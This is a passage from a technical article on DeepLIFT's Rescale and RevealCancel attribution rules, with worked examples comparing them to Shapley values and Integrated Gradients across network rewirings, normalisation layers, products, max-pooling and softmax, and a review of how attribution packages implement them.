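with (0, 0) as the reference and (9, 3) as the input. The pre-activation goes from −10 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2. Both terms are positive, so the negative group is empty and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. The multiplier is 2/12, and both rules give 1.5 and 0.5.

Both Shapley values are 1. Neither 9 nor 3 alone is enough to switch the unit on, so whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 2.

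The gap widens as the inputs become more unequal. At (9.9, 0.2) the output is 0.1, and both rules give about 0.098 to the first input and 0.002 to the second. The second input gets 2% of the credit, although the unit would be off without it. Its Shapley value is 0.05, half the total.

Saturation produces the reverse case, where either input alone would be enough. In the first section's saturating network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), both terms push the ReLU down, so both rules split the credit in proportion to the inputs. At (3, 1) they give ¾ and ¼. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, because each input alone would raise the output to 1.

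The proportional answer is defensible, since Sundararajan and Najmi's Proportionality axiom requires it for functions of a sum. But people choose RevealCancel to see dependencies, and here it shows no more than Rescale. Integrated Gradients doesn't help either, since it also gives 1.5 and 0.5 at (9, 3).

A threshold of 5 instead of 0 would put the 9 and the 3 in separate groups and give them their exact values, 1 and 1. The modified rule in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* is called RevealCancel-Mean, which suggests a threshold at the mean of the terms. If there were only two terms, that threshold would separate them whenever they were unequal, whatever their signs. The paper reports no increase in asymptotic complexity. With hundreds of terms, though, each group would still contain many that depend on one another.

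### Exact at every unit, wrong for the network

Each failure so far has involved a single unit. Even if every unit had at most two terms, so that RevealCancel found the exact Shapley values at each one, its scores for the whole network could still differ from the network's Shapley values.

They agree if the network has one hidden layer followed by a weighted sum. The Shapley value is additive, meaning that the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values, so the chain rule only has to add up the units. This is why RevealCancel is exact on the min network. The trouble starts with a second nonlinear layer:

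$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1).$$

With (0, 0) as the reference and (3, 1) as the input, the possible combinations are:

| Inputs at their actual values | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ only | 3 | 2 |
| a₂ only | 0 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 1 |

a₁ raises y by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The Shapley value of a₂ is −0.5.

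RevealCancel works on one unit at a time. At the first unit, a₁ raises h by 3 in one order and by 2 in the other, which averages 2.5, and a₂ gets −0.5. The second unit has only one input, h, which moved from 0 to 2 while y moved from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. Multiplying the first unit's scores by ½ gives 1.25 for a₁ and −0.25 for a₂.

The result is wrong even though the attributions at both units are exact Shapley values. The multiplier ½ describes how y changes when h goes from 0 to 2, but when a₁ comes first, h goes to 3 and y changes at an average rate of ⅔. The Shapley value for the full network converts each change in h into a change in y before averaging, whereas the chain rule averages the changes in h first and then converts the average at a single rate. The two procedures agree if y is linear in h, and otherwise only by coincidence.

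Rescale gives the right attributions here, 1.5 and −0.5, but by luck. RevealCancel gives the same values if the network is rewired so that a single unit computes the same function, ReLU(a₁ − a₂ − 1).

Hidden units that share an input cause a further problem. Let a₁ reach the output through two identical units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + a_2).$$

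The two units always cancel, so y depends only on a₂. At (10, 1), with zeros as the reference, the output is 1 and the Shapley values are 0 and 1. RevealCancel puts h₁ and a₂ in the positive group, with a multiplier of 6/11, and h₂ in the negative group, with a multiplier of ½. It therefore gives a₁ a score of 10·(6/11) − 10·½ ≈ 0.45 and a₂ a score of 6/11 ≈ 0.55.

An input that has no effect on the output therefore gets almost half of the credit, and its share approaches one half as a₁ grows. As in the earlier network with three hidden units, RevealCancel treats units that share an input as if they could change separately. Here it evaluates the last unit with h₁ at 10 and h₂ at 0, a combination that no value of a₁ can produce. Rescale scores this network correctly because it uses the same multiplier for both routes, so their contributions cancel.

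Using finer groups inside RevealCancel would not be enough to make it exact. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* discusses ShapNets, whose hidden units take only about two to four inputs, so that one can compute exact Shapley values at every unit. The scores for the whole network are exact with one hidden layer but biased with more, and the survey attributes this bias to the layer-by-layer procedure.

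The survey also covers Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which avoids multiplying local scores. For each possible number of present inputs, it passes an approximate distribution of activations through the whole network. DASP had a lower bias than DeepLIFT in its developers' tests, but the number of model evaluations it needs can grow with the square of the number of inputs, to on the order of 600,000 for a 784-pixel digit. It is still biased because it assumes that the inputs to each hidden unit are independent, which is false when units share inputs.

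### What Lundberg and Lee claimed

DeepLIFT does not in general compute a network's Shapley values, though the literature can give that impression. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), made the narrower claim that DeepLIFT's scores are Shapley values for "a linearized version of the deep network". This is correct but weak, because it holds for any choice of multipliers. Once the multipliers are fixed, they define a linear function of the inputs, and the Shapley values of a linear function are its weights times the changes in the inputs. In the two-layer example, RevealCancel's linear function gives an output of 1.25 at (3, 0), where the real network gives 2.

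In the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. They call the result a fast approximation, and their last equation has an approximation sign and the label "linear approximation", although they also wrote that the method turns the components' values into values "for the whole network", which sounds exact. They state that DeepLIFT approximates their SHAP values under the assumptions that the input features are independent and the deep model is linear.

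The motivation for Deep SHAP was consistency, which implies that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. The components' values are consistent, but the combined scores may not be. RevealCancel gives a₁ a score of 1.25 in the two-layer network above and 1.5 in the single unit that computes the same function, so it violates consistency even though every local step is exact.

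Shrikumar and colleagues introduced RevealCancel as an improved approximation of the Shapley values. It usually approximates them better than Rescale does at a single unit, but not necessarily across a whole network, since Rescale was closer in both examples above.

Lundberg and Lee, together with Hugh Chen, later revised how Deep SHAP uses references. The 2017 version compared each input with one average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* proves that one should instead compute Shapley values against each reference separately and average the results. This corrects the choice of reference, but each score in the average still contains the chain rule's error.

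## Can two networks that compute the same function get different scores?

Under either rule, two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. In the previous section's example, RevealCancel gave a₁ a score of 1.25 in a two-layer network and 1.5 in a single unit that computes the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, even if their implementations differ. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to always give functionally equivalent networks identical attributions.

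Their reason is that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that doesn't involve the network's wiring. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already set the same requirement and named DeepLIFT among the methods that fail it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that attributions from methods that violate this axiom may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decision surface.

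Integrated Gradients gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, because a function's gradients don't depend on how a network computes it. So does the Shapley value, which uses only the network's outputs.

### Why finite differences depend on the wiring

Ordinary derivatives obey the chain rule, so one can differentiate f with respect to g directly or go through an intermediate quantity h, and the answer is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule fails in general. With Δ for the change from reference to input, their formula amounts to

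$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g} \neq \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g}.$$

The change in h cancels on the right, so the two sides are equal whenever h changes. Finite slopes therefore multiply exactly in a chain of functions with one input each, and the formula doesn't show the problem.

Two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores if the function has several inputs. When only one input changes, summation-to-delta determines its multiplier. When two inputs change, summation-to-delta gives one equation for two unknown multipliers, and many pairs satisfy it. DeepLIFT computes a pair by applying its rules at each unit in turn, so the result depends on which units the network has.

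### The same function, wired two ways

Take two networks with inputs x₁ and x₂:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))-1\bigr).$$

Network A subtracts the threshold of 1 from x₁ before x₂ comes in. Network B subtracts x₂ first and the threshold afterwards. To see that they compute the same function, write u for ReLU(x₂), which is never negative, and write each ReLU as a maximum:

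$$A = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,\,x_1-1)-u\bigr) = \max(0,\ -u,\ x_1-1-u) = \max(0,\ x_1-1-u),$$

$$B = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,\,x_1-u)-1\bigr) = \max(0,\ -1,\ x_1-u-1) = \max(0,\ x_1-1-u).$$

The middle terms, −u and −1, drop out because they are never above 0.

The output of both networks rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). In A, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) goes from 0 to 2 while its pre-activation rises by 3, so its multiplier is ⅔ under either rule. The last ReLU then receives the terms 2 and −1. Rescale gives this ReLU a multiplier of 1, and RevealCancel gives it m⁺ = ¾ and m⁻ = ½.

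In B, the middle ReLU receives 3 and −1. Rescale gives it a multiplier of 1, and RevealCancel gives it m⁺ = ⅚ and m⁻ = ½. The last ReLU has a single input, which rises by 2 while the output rises by 1, so both rules multiply by ½. The scores are:

| Method | x₁ and x₂ in network A | x₁ and x₂ in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.25, −0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
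| Shapley value | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Every pair of scores adds up to 1, so the summation check can't detect the difference. Each rule matches Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value on only one of the two networks.

Rescale goes wrong on A because it uses only the end points. As the input moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the pre-activation of the last unit first falls from 0 to −⅓, because x₂ lowers it from the start while x₁ has no effect until it passes 1. The pre-activation then rises to 1. The last unit is on only for the second half of the path, but Rescale gives it a slope of 1 because its input and output both rise from 0 to 1 between the end points. In B every pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so Rescale matches Integrated Gradients.

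RevealCancel is exact on A because each term that enters the last unit depends on only one input, so adding the terms in both orders is the same as adding the inputs in both orders. In B, the two inputs merge before the last nonlinearity, so the rule makes the averaging error described in the previous section.

The scores can differ in more than size. At (3, 2.5) the output is 0, and RevealCancel gives 1 and −1 on A but 0 and 0 on B. A reader would conclude from A's scores that two strong effects cancelled, but from B's that neither input mattered. Rescale gives zeros on both networks here.

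### The original counterexample

Sundararajan and colleagues used a slightly different pair. They compared A with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

at the same input and reference, and reported DeepLIFT scores of (2, −1) on A and (1.5, −0.5) on the other network. They took these scores from the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, which had no RevealCancel rule. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) on both, so their pair counts against Rescale only. Network B is what shows that RevealCancel fails the axiom too.

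The two networks illustrate a concern raised in the paper. If an architecture has more degrees of freedom than a function needs, two sets of weights can produce the same function, and training may end at either one depending on the starting weights. The two networks have the same layers and connections and differ only in whether the −1 is the bias of the first unit or the last. Two training runs could therefore produce the same predictions but different Rescale scores.

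Some common changes that preserve a network's function also preserve its scores under both rules, though. One is reordering the hidden units in a layer. Another is doubling the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU and halving its outgoing weights, which keeps all the terms at the next layer the same.

The best evidence here on how much an equivalent rewiring can change scores in a full-size network is for LRP, a relative of DeepLIFT. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested LRP with its z⁺ rule, which passes credit only along positive contributions. In the test, some regions of the image have no connection to the output being explained, so they should get no credit. The paper adds neurons to VGG19, an image classifier. These neurons collect signals from the disconnected regions and cancel each other in the next layer. The outputs stay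 the same, but nearly all of the attribution moves to those regions.

The previous section's network with two identical units showed that RevealCancel has a milder form of this weakness. That example does not affect Rescale. The VGG19 test did not include DeepLIFT, so it does not show how much RevealCancel scores would change in a large network.

### A layer that does nothing

RevealCancel's main selling point is the minimum of two inputs, where it gives each input half of the credit. One redundant layer is enough to undo this. The network is o = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), with (5, 3) as the input and zeros as the reference. Insert a linear layer with a weight of 1 and no bias between the weighted sum and the ReLU:

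$$h = i_1 - i_2, \qquad h' = 1\cdot h, \qquad o = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h').$$

The function is the same. The following derivation uses only the Linear rule as Shrikumar and colleagues define it.

At h, the terms are 5 and −3, so Δh⁺ = 5, Δh⁻ = −3 and Δh = 2. At h′ there is a single input, h, with a weight of 1. The Linear rule sorts inputs by the sign of the weight times the *net* change, which is 1 · 2 = 2. This is positive, so the whole of h goes into the positive group, including its negative piece:

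$$\Delta h'^{+} = 1\cdot(\Delta h^+ + \Delta h^-) = 5-3 = 2, \qquad \Delta h'^{-} = 0.$$

The ReLU now sees a positive change of 2 and no negative change. With an empty negative group, RevealCancel reduces to Rescale:

$$m^+ = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0)}{2} = 1.$$

Propagating back through h′ and h gives contributions to the ReLU of 5 from i₁ and −3 from i₂. The final scores are 5 − 5 = 0 for i₁ and 3 for i₂. These match Rescale's scores, whereas RevealCancel gave 1.5 and 1.5 on the network without the extra layer. At (3, 5) the net change is −2, so the ReLU stays off and its multiplier is 0. The scores are 3 and 0, which again match Rescale's.

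Adding a copying layer before network A's last ReLU also changes its RevealCancel scores from (1.5, −0.5) to (2, −1), the same scores Rescale gives.

The derivation holds for any weight and bias, not just a weight of 1. If a layer between the weighted sum and the activation function gives each unit only one input, that input falls entirely into one group, so RevealCancel becomes Rescale at that activation. Extra linear layers don't change Rescale's scores, because the multipliers of two consecutive linear layers multiply to give the weights of the merged layer.

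### Batch normalisation

Few people insert identity layers on purpose, but many networks have a layer of just this kind. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each channel, and the usual place for it in image classifiers such as VGG and ResNet is directly after a convolution and before the ReLU. Once training is over, its constants are fixed, and it computes

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

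for each unit, where μ and σ² are a stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant. Each z′ has one input. If a program treats this as a separate linear layer, RevealCancel turns into Rescale at every ReLU that follows one.

The remedy is the one already mentioned for innsight, folding the normalisation into the convolution beforehand, and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives the formulas. With w and b as the convolution's weights and bias, the merged layer has

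$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\,(b-\mu)+\beta.$$

The paper calls this canonization, which means replacing a model with an equivalent one that lacks the troublesome parts. After the merge, the ReLU receives its terms directly, so RevealCancel can sort them by sign again. If a network's order is normalisation, ReLU, convolution, the paper first swaps the normalisation and the ReLU, which shifts the ReLU's threshold, and then merges the normalisation into the convolution.

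The packages differ in what they do:

- innsight, as noted earlier, falls back on Rescale at these activations. By the derivation above, a literal reading of the Linear rule would give the same scores, so this is less of a departure from the 2017 method than it seems.
- The README of the DeepLIFT package doesn't mention batch normalisation among the supported layers, so a user who wants RevealCancel should fold it in before converting the model.
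- Captum has no special rule for batch normalisation and uses its ordinary gradient. This is correct for Rescale if the model is in evaluation mode. In training mode, the layer normalises with the statistics of the current batch, in which Captum has mixed the inputs with the references, and the gradient is no longer the right multiplier.
- Zennit, a PyTorch package for LRP, can do the merge itself. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) shows the option that folds batch normalisation into neighbouring linear layers before the attribution starts.

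Checking only the total of the scores doesn't reveal which treatment a program applied. One of innsight's automated checks, in win-builder's *test DeepLift* (2023), compares the sum of the RevealCancel scores with the true change in output, so (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) would both pass. Running the minimum network with and without a normalisation layer is a better test and takes a few minutes.

### Explaining the function or the computation

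DeepLIFT's developers acknowledge this problem. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) write that DeepLIFT "uses knowledge of the internal structure of the network" and could therefore give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks. They conclude that, for this reason, it may not always be the preferred method, even though it did well in their experiments. The difference can be more than slight, as the change from (1.5, 1.5) to (0, 3) shows.

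A better reply is that a network's computation is a legitimate thing to explain in its own right. Network A applies the threshold to x₁ alone, so 2 of the 3 that x₁ supplies gets through, and x₂ then subtracts 1. Rescale's scores of 2 and −1 describe these steps exactly. Network B applies the threshold to the difference between the inputs, which halves both contributions. On this view, the scores differ because the networks compute the function differently. Someone who wants to prune or repair a network needs to know which units carry the signal, and that depends on the wiring. For example, A has a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − 1), and B does not.

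Sundararajan and colleagues say they aim to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and they write in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

But if scores describe a network's wiring, a difference between two networks' scores is no evidence that their outputs depend on the input differently. Suppose two laboratories train networks that make identical predictions about where a protein binds to DNA, and the networks give the same letter different scores. The letter has the same effect on both networks' predictions, so the difference in scores can't reflect that effect, let alone anything about the protein. This is a serious drawback for the many DeepLIFT users who want to learn about the data.

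The reply also doesn't cover the identity layer. Nobody wants an explanation of the step that copies a number, or of the choice to store a scaling factor in its own layer rather than in the weights. Researchers could solve this part by agreeing to merge all consecutive linear layers, including batch normalisation, before applying RevealCancel, and to report that they did so. This convention would not make A and B agree, because their nonlinear units are in different places.

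## What happens at units that combine several inputs?

The Rescale and RevealCancel rules both need a unit with a single pre-activation, a sum whose change the Linear rule can divide among its terms. Many networks also contain units that multiply activations together, pick the largest of a group, or divide each activation by a total. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues left recurrent networks and max operations as open questions. Later software and papers add rules for such units, and the choice among these rules can matter more than the choice between Rescale and RevealCancel.

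### Products

A widely used recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), controls its memory with gates. A gate is a sigmoid output between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies a stored value by it, which keeps all, some or none of the value. The gate and the value both depend on the input, so both can differ from their reference values. The change in a product of a and b is

$$\Delta(ab) = b^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

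The term b⁰Δa is the effect of changing a alone, and a⁰Δb is the effect of changing b alone. The joint term ΔaΔb is nonzero only if both factors change, and a rule has to divide it between them.

When software implements DeepLIFT as a modified gradient, it replaces the derivative only at activation functions. A product then keeps its ordinary gradient, which is b for the factor a and a for the factor b. The scores add up to

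$$b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b = \Delta(ab) + \Delta a\,\Delta b,$$

so the joint change counts twice.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With (3, 2) as the input and zeros as the reference, both ReLUs go from 0 to 2, and the output goes from 0 to 4. The pre-activation of ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 3, so its Rescale multiplier is ⅔, while the multiplier of ReLU(x₂) is 1. The ordinary gradient of the product with respect to each factor is 2. So x₁ gets 3 · ⅔ · 2 = 4 and x₂ gets 2 · 1 · 2 = 4, which add up to 8 even though the output changed by only 4.

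The error can grow with the number of products. Suppose a stored value rises from 0 to 1 and passes through T gates, each of which goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The output rises from 0 to 0.9ᵀ, but the scores add up to (1 + 4T/9) times that amount. With ten gates, the scores total 5.4 times the change in the output.

Ancona and colleagues found that this form of DeepLIFT did not produce meaningful results on an LSTM that classified film reviews. They advise against using it wherever a network multiplies activations. PyTorch's built-in LSTM also doesn't expose its tanh and sigmoid units. According to Captum's documentation, the library therefore can't reach them, and users have to build the LSTM out of separate operations.

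### How to divide the joint change

One remedy is to treat the gate as if it were a fixed weight, so that all the credit goes to the value it multiplies. The README of the DeepLIFT package describes this as the approach of Poerner and colleagues, who followed earlier work by Arras and colleagues on LRP. Another remedy is to give each factor half of the joint change:

$$C_a = \left(b^0+\tfrac12\Delta b\right)\Delta a, \qquad C_b = \left(a^0+\tfrac12\Delta a\right)\Delta b.$$

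Each factor's multiplier is then the mean of the other factor's reference and actual values. SHAP's *DeepExplainer* uses this equal split, and Captum has adopted it too. On the function from Ancona and colleagues, the choices give:

| Rule at the product | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| ReLU(x₂) treated as a weight | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) treated as a weight | 0 | 4 | 4 |
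| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

The equal split gives the Shapley values here, because neither input alone raises the output above 0. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a larger share. Along the straight line from the reference, ReLU(x₂) rises from the start, while ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at 0 for the first third. ReLU(x₂) has already reached ⅔ when ReLU(x₁ − 1) starts to rise, so it averages 4/3 over the part of the path where x₁ affects the output. The equal split uses only the end points, where ReLU(x₂) averages 1.

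Treating the gate as a weight preserves the total only if the value is 0 on the reference or the gate doesn't change. Otherwise the attributions omit a⁰Δb, the reference value times the change in the gate. If the value goes from 1 to 2 and the gate from 0.5 to 1, the product rises by 1.5, but the rule assigns only 1 to the value and nothing to the gate. A bigger drawback is that the rule ignores any effect an input has through a gate. If the word "not" closes a gate that would otherwise let a positive signal through, it gets no score for doing so.

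Even so, the approach did well in a benchmark on language tasks by Poerner and colleagues, who used the Rescale rule and rated DeepLIFT among the most effective methods they tested. They did not compare it with *DeepExplainer*. The DeepLIFT developers write in the README that they have not studied whether the gate-as-weight approach is appropriate.

Credit for a product must also be split in attention, the central operation of most language models. Each position in a text takes a weighted sum of the values at other positions, and the weights also depend on the text. Suppose a weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and the value it multiplies goes from 0 to 10, so the product rises by 9. The equal split gives the value 0.7 · 10 = 7 and the weight 0.4 · 5 = 2. The weight's share then passes back to the words that determined the weight. A rule that holds the weights constant gives those words no credit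 for their effect on the weight.

When a network multiplies three factors, the attributions again depend on how it groups the multiplications. Let a, b and c rise from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so their product rises from 0 to 6. If the network computes (ab)c, the equal split gives 3 to c and 1.5 each to a and b. If it computes a(bc), a gets 3 and the others get 1.5 each. Kakati and Puhan avoid this by dividing the three-way product in one step. Each factor gets its own effect, half of every two-way joint change it takes part in, and a third of the three-way joint change. In this example, each factor gets 2. They prove that this method equals the average over the three possible groupings.

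### DeepExplain and DeepExplainer

Two packages with confusingly similar names handle products differently. DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues, uses ordinary gradients, so its scores will probably fail to add up on LSTMs and attention. SHAP's *DeepExplainer* uses the equal split. The README recommends *DeepExplainer* for networks with such operations, and also for DNA models that need freshly shuffled references for each sequence.

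DeepExplain can be faster than *DeepExplainer* when there are many examples and only one reference, because it can process many examples in one GPU batch. *DeepExplainer* handles one example per batch, together with all of its references.

Captum applies its two-input rule to division, minimum and maximum as well as multiplication, so its scores for the minimum network depend on how the programmer writes the code. If the programmer writes min(i₁, i₂) as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum uses Rescale and gives the input (5, 3) scores of 0 and 3. If the programmer calls PyTorch's `minimum` function, Captum averages over the two orders of the inputs and gives 1.5 and 1.5, the same as RevealCancel.

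### Max-pooling

Max-pooling replaces a group of activations with the largest one, usually to record whether a pattern appeared anywhere in a region. Its ordinary gradient is 1 for the largest activation and 0 for the rest. If all activations in the group have the same reference value, attributions based on this gradient add up to the output's change, because the largest activation changes by the same amount as the output. This can fail if the reference values differ. For example, if the reference values are (0, 3) and the actual values are (5, 1), the output rises by 2, from 3 to 5, but the gradient attributes a change of 5 to the first activation.

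*DeepExplainer* assigns the whole output change to a single activation, the one that is largest on the actual input if the output rose, or largest on the reference if it fell. Here the 5 gets a score of 2 and the other activation gets 0. With reference (0, 3) and input (2, 1), the output falls from 3 to 2, so the second activation gets −1. Captum uses the same rule. The rule never divides by zero, because the activation it picks always changes by at least as much as the output.

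The DeepLIFT developers write that they had not noticed problems in practice from the failure of the plain gradient. One would expect this in a convolutional network where every position has the same reference, as with fixed letter frequencies for DNA. Shuffled sequences give different reference activations at different positions, so the total attribution can be wrong.

The corrected rule still shares a weakness with Rescale. With a zero reference and activations of 5 and 4.9, it gives all the credit to the 5. If the 4.9 rises to 5.1, all the credit moves to that input. The Shapley values, 2.55 and 2.45 before the change, move only slightly. If a DNA sequence contains two copies of a motif, max-pooling under this rule can therefore give one copy a large score and the other none. Lundberg and Lee had proposed a rule for the maximum based on Shapley values, but according to the README it doesn't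 scale well.

### Normalisation

Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so the Linear rule covers it. Layer normalisation and its simpler relative RMS normalisation do not. RMS normalisation divides every activation in a group by the root mean square of that group on the current input:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here d is the number of activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every output depends on every input through r.

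For the activations (3, 4), r is 3.54 and the first output is 0.849. The ordinary gradient times the input gives 0.54 to the 3 and −0.54 to the 4, which sum to zero. This happens because scaling all the activations by the same factor leaves the outputs unchanged (apart from ε), so the gradient along that direction is zero. With a zero reference, attributions from ordinary gradients at a normalisation layer therefore sum to zero instead of to the output.

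Some LRP methods, including MambaLRP, hold the denominator constant. With a zero reference, they give scores of 0.849 to the 3 and 0 to the 4, which add up to the correct total. With other references, they can miss the change in output. If the activations go from (3, 0) to (3, 4), the first output falls from 1.414 to 0.849 only because the denominator grew, so these methods give that fall a score of 0.

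*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for attributing language model responses, treats normalisation as a product of x and 1/r and applies the equal split. It passes the part assigned to 1/r back to the activations that changed r. In the example, the second activation gets −0.566, the entire fall.

This rule can give useless scores to individual activations when the reference is all zeros, which is the default in much attribution software. If ε is 10⁻⁶, then 1/r on the reference is 1,000. For the input (3, 4), the paper's formula gives the first activation a score of about 961 and the second about −960, although they add up to the correct 0.849. Liang and colleagues use real token embeddings as the reference, which avoids this problem at the first normalisation layer.

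Captum has no rule for layer normalisation or for PyTorch's built-in attention function, `scaled_dot_product_attention`, so it uses their ordinary gradients. It does apply special rules to attention written out as matrix products and a softmax.

### Softmax

The softmax turns a list of scores z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Classifiers use softmax to produce their outputs, and attention uses it to produce its weights. Raising one score lowers the probability of all the others.

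Captum's rule for softmax layers treats each probability as if it depended only on its own score and applies Rescale. If two scores go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the probability of the first class falls from 0.5 to 0.119. The increase in the first score would have raised this probability by itself, but the second score increased more. Captum attributes −0.381 to the first score and 0 to the second, even though the increase in the second score caused the drop.

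When softmax is written as a function call, Captum uses a separate rule that breaks it down into exponentials, a sum and a division. This rule also gives −0.381 and 0 here. For numerical safety, the code first subtracts the largest score from all the others, and it applies Rescale to that subtraction one score at a time.

Liang and colleagues derive a rule that respects the competition. They first use the Rescale multiplier for the step from log-probabilities to probabilities:

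$$\ell_i = \frac{\Delta p_i}{\Delta \log p_i}.$$

The log-probability of i is its score minus a quantity that is the same for all scores. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the change in that shared quantity must equal the average of the score changes, weighted by ℓ. This gives

$$\Delta p_i = \ell_i\left(\Delta z_i - \frac{\sum_j \ell_j\,\Delta z_j}{\sum_j \ell_j}\right).$$

In the example, the first score gets +0.19 and the rival gets −0.57. The signs now make sense, and the attributions are close to the Shapley values of +0.15 and −0.53.

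### Explaining the logit or the probability

A sigmoid or softmax at the end of a classifier creates another problem, which appears even if its rule is correct. Shrikumar and colleagues use the output o = σ(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 0 on the reference, where o is 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost exactly 1, and the inputs get scores of 0.5 and 0. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, and each gets 0.25. The first input has doubled, but its score has halved. (The paper says the output at (100, 100) is "still very close to 0", which is a misprint.)

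This happens because summation-to-delta requires the scores to add up to the change in output, which is at most 0.5 however strong the evidence is. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute the scores for the logit, the number that enters the final sigmoid or softmax. The scores are then 50 and 0 in one case and 100 and 100 in the other.

Under Rescale, the final sigmoid multiplies every score for a given example by the same number, which distorts comparisons between examples but doesn't change the ranking of features within one. Under RevealCancel, the positive and negative terms can get different multipliers, so the ranking within an example can change too.

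Scores computed on the logits before a softmax also have a drawback, because a class's logit doesn't reflect the other classes. A feature that adds 5 to every class's logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it gets a score of 5 for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's average score over all classes, which leaves 0. If the feature adds 5 to the logit of one of ten classes and 4 to the other nine, the average is 4.1 and the adjusted score for the first class is 0.9.

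The quickstart example in the DeepLIFT package's README sets the target layer to −1, the last layer. According to the comments above it, the target should be −2 for sigmoid and softmax models. Someone who copies the code unchanged for one of these models will get attributions for the output probability.

### What the additivity check can catch

Adding up the scores is a simple test for many of these faults. SHAP's *DeepExplainer* compares the input with a set of background samples, and its scores should sum to f(x) − E[f(x)], the output on the input minus the average output on the samples. SHAP raises an error if the sum is too far from this difference.

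The check detects the double counting at products, where the scores added up to 8 instead of 4. It can also detect an unsupported operation that falls back on its ordinary gradient. Users can turn the check off with `check_additivity=False`, but this removes only the error message and doesn't correct the scores. It is worth first finding out which operation caused the gap, because the cause could be harmless rounding error or a missing rule, which makes the scores wrong.

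Passing the check shows much less, because very different scores can pass. In the product example, four of the five rows in the table pass, with scores for x₁ that range from 0 to 4. The normalisation scores of 961 and −960 also pass, as does the softmax score with the wrong sign. Errors in different parts of a network can also cancel. For example, the gradient's excess at a product is ΔaΔb, which is negative if one factor rose and the other fell, so it can offset a positive excess elsewhere.

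Kakati and Puhan measured how much freedom the check leaves. Their method, MambaLIFT, applies to VMamba, whose memory at each step adds a product of three quantities and carries the rest of the memory forward by multiplying it with a changing coefficient. They replaced one rule at a time and compared the resulting pixel scores with those of their standard method on 1,000 images:

| Rule | Sum of scores, relative to the output change | Rank correlation with the standard scores |
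|---|---|---|
| Three-way product split in pairs | 1 | 0.995–0.997 |
| Joint changes assigned to the factor that changes last | 1 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Memory carried with the coefficient from the actual input | 1 | 0.94 |
| Memory carried with the coefficient from the reference | 1 | 0.54 |
| Joint changes in the three-way product left out | −0.007 | 0.15 |

Only the last row would fail the check. Pairing the three factors in a different order hardly changes the attributions in this model, but using the reference coefficient for the memory gives very different attributions for the same prediction.

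### DeltaTrace on language models

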